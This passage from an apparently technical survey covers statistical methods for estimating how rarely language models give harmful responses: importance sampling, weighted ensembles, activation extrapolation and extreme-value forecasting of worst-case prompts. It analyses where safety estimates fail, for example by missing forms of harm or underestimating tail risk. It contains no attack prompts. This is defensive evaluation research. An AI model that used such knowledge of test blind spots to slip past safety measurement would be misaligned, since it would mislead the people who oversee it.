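In 99.9% of tests with 1,000 responses, the second form never appears and the estimate of log μ is about 0.74 instead of 1.16. In the remaining tests it is about 7. The average over all tests is 0.42 too low. The relative variance is about 118,000, 25 times that of ordinary sampling. If the second form made up nine tenths of the harm, the usual estimate would be 0.20, lower than the average estimate from ordinary sampling.

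The usual warning signs do not appear. About 500 of the 1,000 responses are harmful, and the standard error is 0.0015, although the actual error is 0.42. Testers often also compute the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, and which falls when a few weights dominate. Here the harmful responses all have equal weights, so their effective sample size is about 500, the highest possible.

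One protection is to draw half of the responses from the original model and treat the whole sample as coming from an equal mixture of that model and the proposal. No weight can then exceed 2, so the estimate can't be much noisier than with ordinary sampling. But the second form still appears in only about 2.5% of tests. The responses from the original model also provide an upper confidence bound that doesn't depend on the proposal.

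Importance sampling is also difficult with language models because the weight of a response is a product of one ratio for each word. If the two models' probabilities typically differ by 10% at each word, and the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed, the relative variance of the weights is 1.7 after 100 words, 147 after 500 and about 22,000 after 1,000. A proposal that differs only slightly from the original at each word can therefore be useless for long responses.

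### Five safety-trained models

Angell and colleagues used a deliberately less safe version of each model as its proposal. To control the weights, they could mix the proposal's probabilities with the original model's at each word, and they could switch back to the original model after a set number of words. Words generated after the switch don't change the weight. Mixing at each word limits the weights much less tightly than mixing whole responses. With equal mixing, a 100-word response could in principle have a weight of 2¹⁰⁰.

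Their ordinary sampling, described earlier, gives the scale of the problem for all five models.

| Model | Requests with a harmful most-probable response | Requests with a harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For each model, they used 10% of the requests to choose one proposal, then drew 1,000 responses from it for every request. The resulting harm probabilities generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses. They report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around 0.0001. In a separate test on flattery and invented facts, importance sampling had a larger advantage for flattery, which was rarer.

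A gain of 10 to 20 times is useful but far smaller than in the ideal case, where the relative variance fell by a factor of more than 30,000. If 1,000 responses from the proposal are as informative as 10,000 to 20,000 ordinary ones, the bias of the log μ estimate in the running example would be roughly −0.26 to −0.13.

Zero estimates make the comparison harder to interpret. When Angell and colleagues compare estimates on a logarithmic scale, they leave out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary responses was harmful, and raise estimates below 10⁻⁶ to that value. For Olmo-3-7B, the first rule would remove about 257 of the 313 requests, including those that most need a better method than ordinary sampling. The rule also selects for overestimates, because a request with a true probability of 0.00001 stays in the comparison only if a harmful response happens to appear, and its reference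 value is then at least ten times too high.

The minimum affects any average of log errors. For a true probability of 0.0001, an estimate of zero counts as a natural-log error of 4.6. With a minimum of 10⁻⁹, the same estimate would count as an error of 11.5. Ordinary sampling gives more zeros, so part of any measured advantage over it depends on the choice of minimum.

The smallest estimates are the hardest to check. An estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4 could mean that harm is extraordinarily rare, or that the proposal produced only unlikely forms of it. Markov's inequality limits overestimates but not underestimates, as with the K-sample bound. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword that request 25 times without trying to get round the safeguards, the highest estimated probability of harm was 0.0015. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, rewording raised the estimate from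 zero to 0.14.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on a model available only through a company's interface. It also relies on a judge, and if the judge misses a kind of harm, a proposal that produces that harm more often won't help. Angell and colleagues tested models without hidden reasoning. They explain how to extend the method to reasoning models by including the probability of the whole chain of thought in the importance weight, but long chains would probably make the importance weights much more variable.

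### Other routes to rare responses

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a proposal by changing the weights of the original model. Training pushes the proposal towards the rare event and, at each word, penalises it for departing from the original. They adjust the penalty's strength according to the effective sample size. They point out that the methods of Angell and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues need examples of the event first, which can be as hard to get as the estimate. Their own method needs only a score that rises as a response gets closer to the event.

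They tested more than 300 events with independently known probabilities, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation used for training. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the known probability. These are the best results for events that rare, but the events were chosen because their probabilities could be checked, and harm as a judge defines it is less clear-cut. Also, if the proposal never produces some form of harm, the effective sample size won't show that it is missing.

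Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model instead of a proposal. The model writes many responses in parallel. At intervals, the method groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to lead to the event, then resamples the groups to about the same size. For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished responses look dangerous. The method copies them at random until there are 500, each with weight 0.01/500 = 0.00002, and cuts the other 990 down to 500, each with weight 0.00198. Each group's total weight stays the same, so the final estimate is unbiased however the groups are chosen, though poor grouping makes it noisier.

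Liu and colleagues compared the methods on a toxic-story task with a probability of about 0.0000124, using 14,336 samples per estimate and 40 repetitions. The last row, for ordinary sampling, follows from the binomial distribution.

| Method | Average estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation (× 10⁻⁵) | Estimates of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% |
| Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% |
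| Weighted ensemble, best grouping | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, random grouping | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% |
| Ordinary sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |

Both methods that use proposals have a larger standard deviation than ordinary sampling, probably because of occasional huge weights. They are still far more useful for estimating a logarithm, because they seldom return zero. The average estimates don't distinguish the methods, because the reference value comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million and has a standard error of 28%. Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, but two of the three harm probabilities they report in detail were 2.6% and 3.8%, high enough for ordinary sampling to work.

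The clearest difference appeared when they widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling. Under the widest definition, the probability was 0.000289. The methods of Zhao and colleagues and of Angell and colleagues, whose proposals were built for the narrow definition, estimated 0.000113 and 0.000121 from their existing samples, about 60% too low. The weighted ensemble's estimates stayed within 15%. This is the two-form example in practice, and it matters for safety tests because definitions of harm often change.

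*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method, RARETRAP, that writes a small probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities, each for a more severe event given the previous, milder one. If a probability of 0.0001 splits into four steps of one in ten, and the tester can draw 1,000 independent samples at each step, the bias of the estimated log p is only about −0.018. If the tester instead drew 4,000 ordinary samples, two thirds of tests would contain no harm. The method, like fitting a distribution to the tail, helps only if mild events lead to severe ones.

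Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a score differently. They repeatedly make random changes to responses, favouring changes that move the score towards a chosen value, and then reweight the results. Their experiments measured the readability of children's stories, not harm. Yang and colleagues found that this method produced no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, because small changes to a response seldom lead to an isolated group of rare responses.

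Re and colleagues reduce the noise after sampling by using the probabilities of words that the model could have chosen but didn't. This lowered the variance of estimates from Dorman and colleagues' method by a median of 12%, equivalent to about 900,000 extra samples. It helps much more when the event is the appearance of an exact phrase, but this larger benefit doesn't extend to harms that can be worded in many ways. When estimating phrase frequencies, the method needed at most 1.3% of the computation of ordinary sampling for half of the targets that could be measured reliably. For phrases of seven or more tokens, four million ordinary samples contained no examples, but the method still gave positive estimates.

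### Rare outputs over random inputs

The randomness can also come from the prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied how often random inputs make small models output a particular token, when the models always choose the most probable next token. The target tokens had true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times per target, and the reference values came from 4.3 billion random inputs.

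Two of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that favour the target token. Another avoided the search by extrapolating from the model's internal activations. It split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, turning n samples into n² artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but it often returned zero when the search failed. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton corrected for this by fitting a formula to each method's estimates. The fit requires the true probabilities, so it wouldn't be possible in a real test.

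Importance sampling works only if the search can reach the inputs that matter. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input with a given output. The search would fail, even though the probability of each output is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random. Extrapolation doesn't need an example of the event, but it assumes that the two parts of the activation are independent. Uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent, especially at their extremes.

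Its successor, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, finds that the artificial combinations overestimate the rarest probabilities most. It replaces them with a stepwise method like RARETRAP's, applied to activations instead of text. The activations come from a fitted distribution with heavier tails than a normal distribution, so the result depends on its shape. The paper traces some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tail. The sampler can also reach activations that no real text would produce.

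The paper introduces a measure of error that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more an underestimate should count than an overestimate. The new method generally has a lower error than the old extrapolation when both count about equally, but the old extrapolation does better when underestimates count much more, because it tends to overestimate. The second weighting is probably more relevant to a safety test, although a method that always overestimates would also do well under it without providing much information. For the rarest tokens, even 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four examples, so the reference values have an error of almost 50%.

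### Forecasting the worst prompt

A test may use 1,000 prompts when the public will send millions. Angell and colleagues note that if F(t) is the share of prompts with harm probability at or below t, the chance that the worst of n new prompts exceeds t is 1 − F(t)ⁿ. They used this formula to predict the worst cases among reworded requests, with good results, but versions of the same request could appear in both the test set and the new set. For any t above the highest harm probability in the test, the observed F(t) is 1, so the formula gives zero risk unless the tester extrapolates.

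Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in large samples. They proceed as follows:

1. Find the harm probability p of each test prompt.
2. Turn it into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
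4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the worst of n prompts.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a harm probability of at least 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts then multiplies −log p by 0.75, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the scores follow a straight line, every further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log p by 0.75 again. The forecast is therefore about 0.006 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 0.02 for the worst of 100,000.

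Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful text, which they could calculate exactly from the model's word probabilities. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. A safety test should preferably overestimate more often than it underestimates, but a one-in-three chance of an underestimate is still large.

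The straight line holds if the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard forms in extreme value theory, and if the test is large enough to reach the part of the tail where that form applies. If a small group of prompts has an unrelated weakness and none of them are in the test, they would not affect the line. Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts, and they note that attackers may adapt. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, far fewer than the billions that a popular model receives.

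### Scores from a few sampled responses

When many different responses count as harmful, the tester has to estimate p by sampling. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment, with 100 responses per prompt, or 500 if fewer than ten prompts had produced the behaviour.

The first comes from the transformation, which is concave for p below about 0.37, so by Jensen's inequality noise in the estimate of p makes a prompt's score too low on average. Moderate errors have little effect when p is near 0.0001, where doubling the estimate raises the score by only 0.08. But an estimate of zero gives a score of minus infinity, and with 100 responses the smallest positive estimate is 0.01. A prompt with a true probability of 0.0001 has a true score of −2.22, but it gets a score of minus infinity in 99% of tests and −1.53 in nearly all the others.

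The second problem works in the opposite direction and comes from selecting the highest scores. Suppose all 1,000 test prompts have a harm probability of 0.01. With 100 responses to each, about 18 prompts produce four or more harmful responses by chance, and three or four of these produce at least five. The ten highest estimates are between about 0.04 and 0.06. A line fitted to them typically forecasts about 0.08 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 0.1 for the worst of 100,000, although no prompt has a harm probability above 0.01.

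Checking the forecast against more sampled prompts might not reveal the error. If the tester draws 100 responses to each of 10,000 new prompts, the highest observed rate will usually be 0.06 or 0.07, close to the forecast of 0.08. Jones and colleagues report accurate forecasts in their sampling experiment, with an average error of 0.17 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, but their reference values came from the same kind of sampling. Their result therefore shows that the observed rates are predictable, but it is weaker evidence that the forecasts match the true probabilities.

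The tester can remove the selection effect by drawing fresh responses to the ten chosen prompts and using only those responses to estimate the prompts' harm probabilities. In the example, the new estimates would average 0.01. Resampling doesn't recover dangerous prompts that the first round missed. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a harm probability of 0.001 and the rest are harmless. A test of 1,000 prompts then contains about ten dangerous ones, and with 100 responses per prompt, the tester will usually find one or none of them.

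Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate the prompt probabilities, and Angell and colleagues present their method as a way to do this. The estimates need not be very precise, because moderate errors change the score little. But if the proposal distribution misses the main form of harm on the most dangerous prompts, those prompts' scores will be too low, and the line will carry that error into the forecast.
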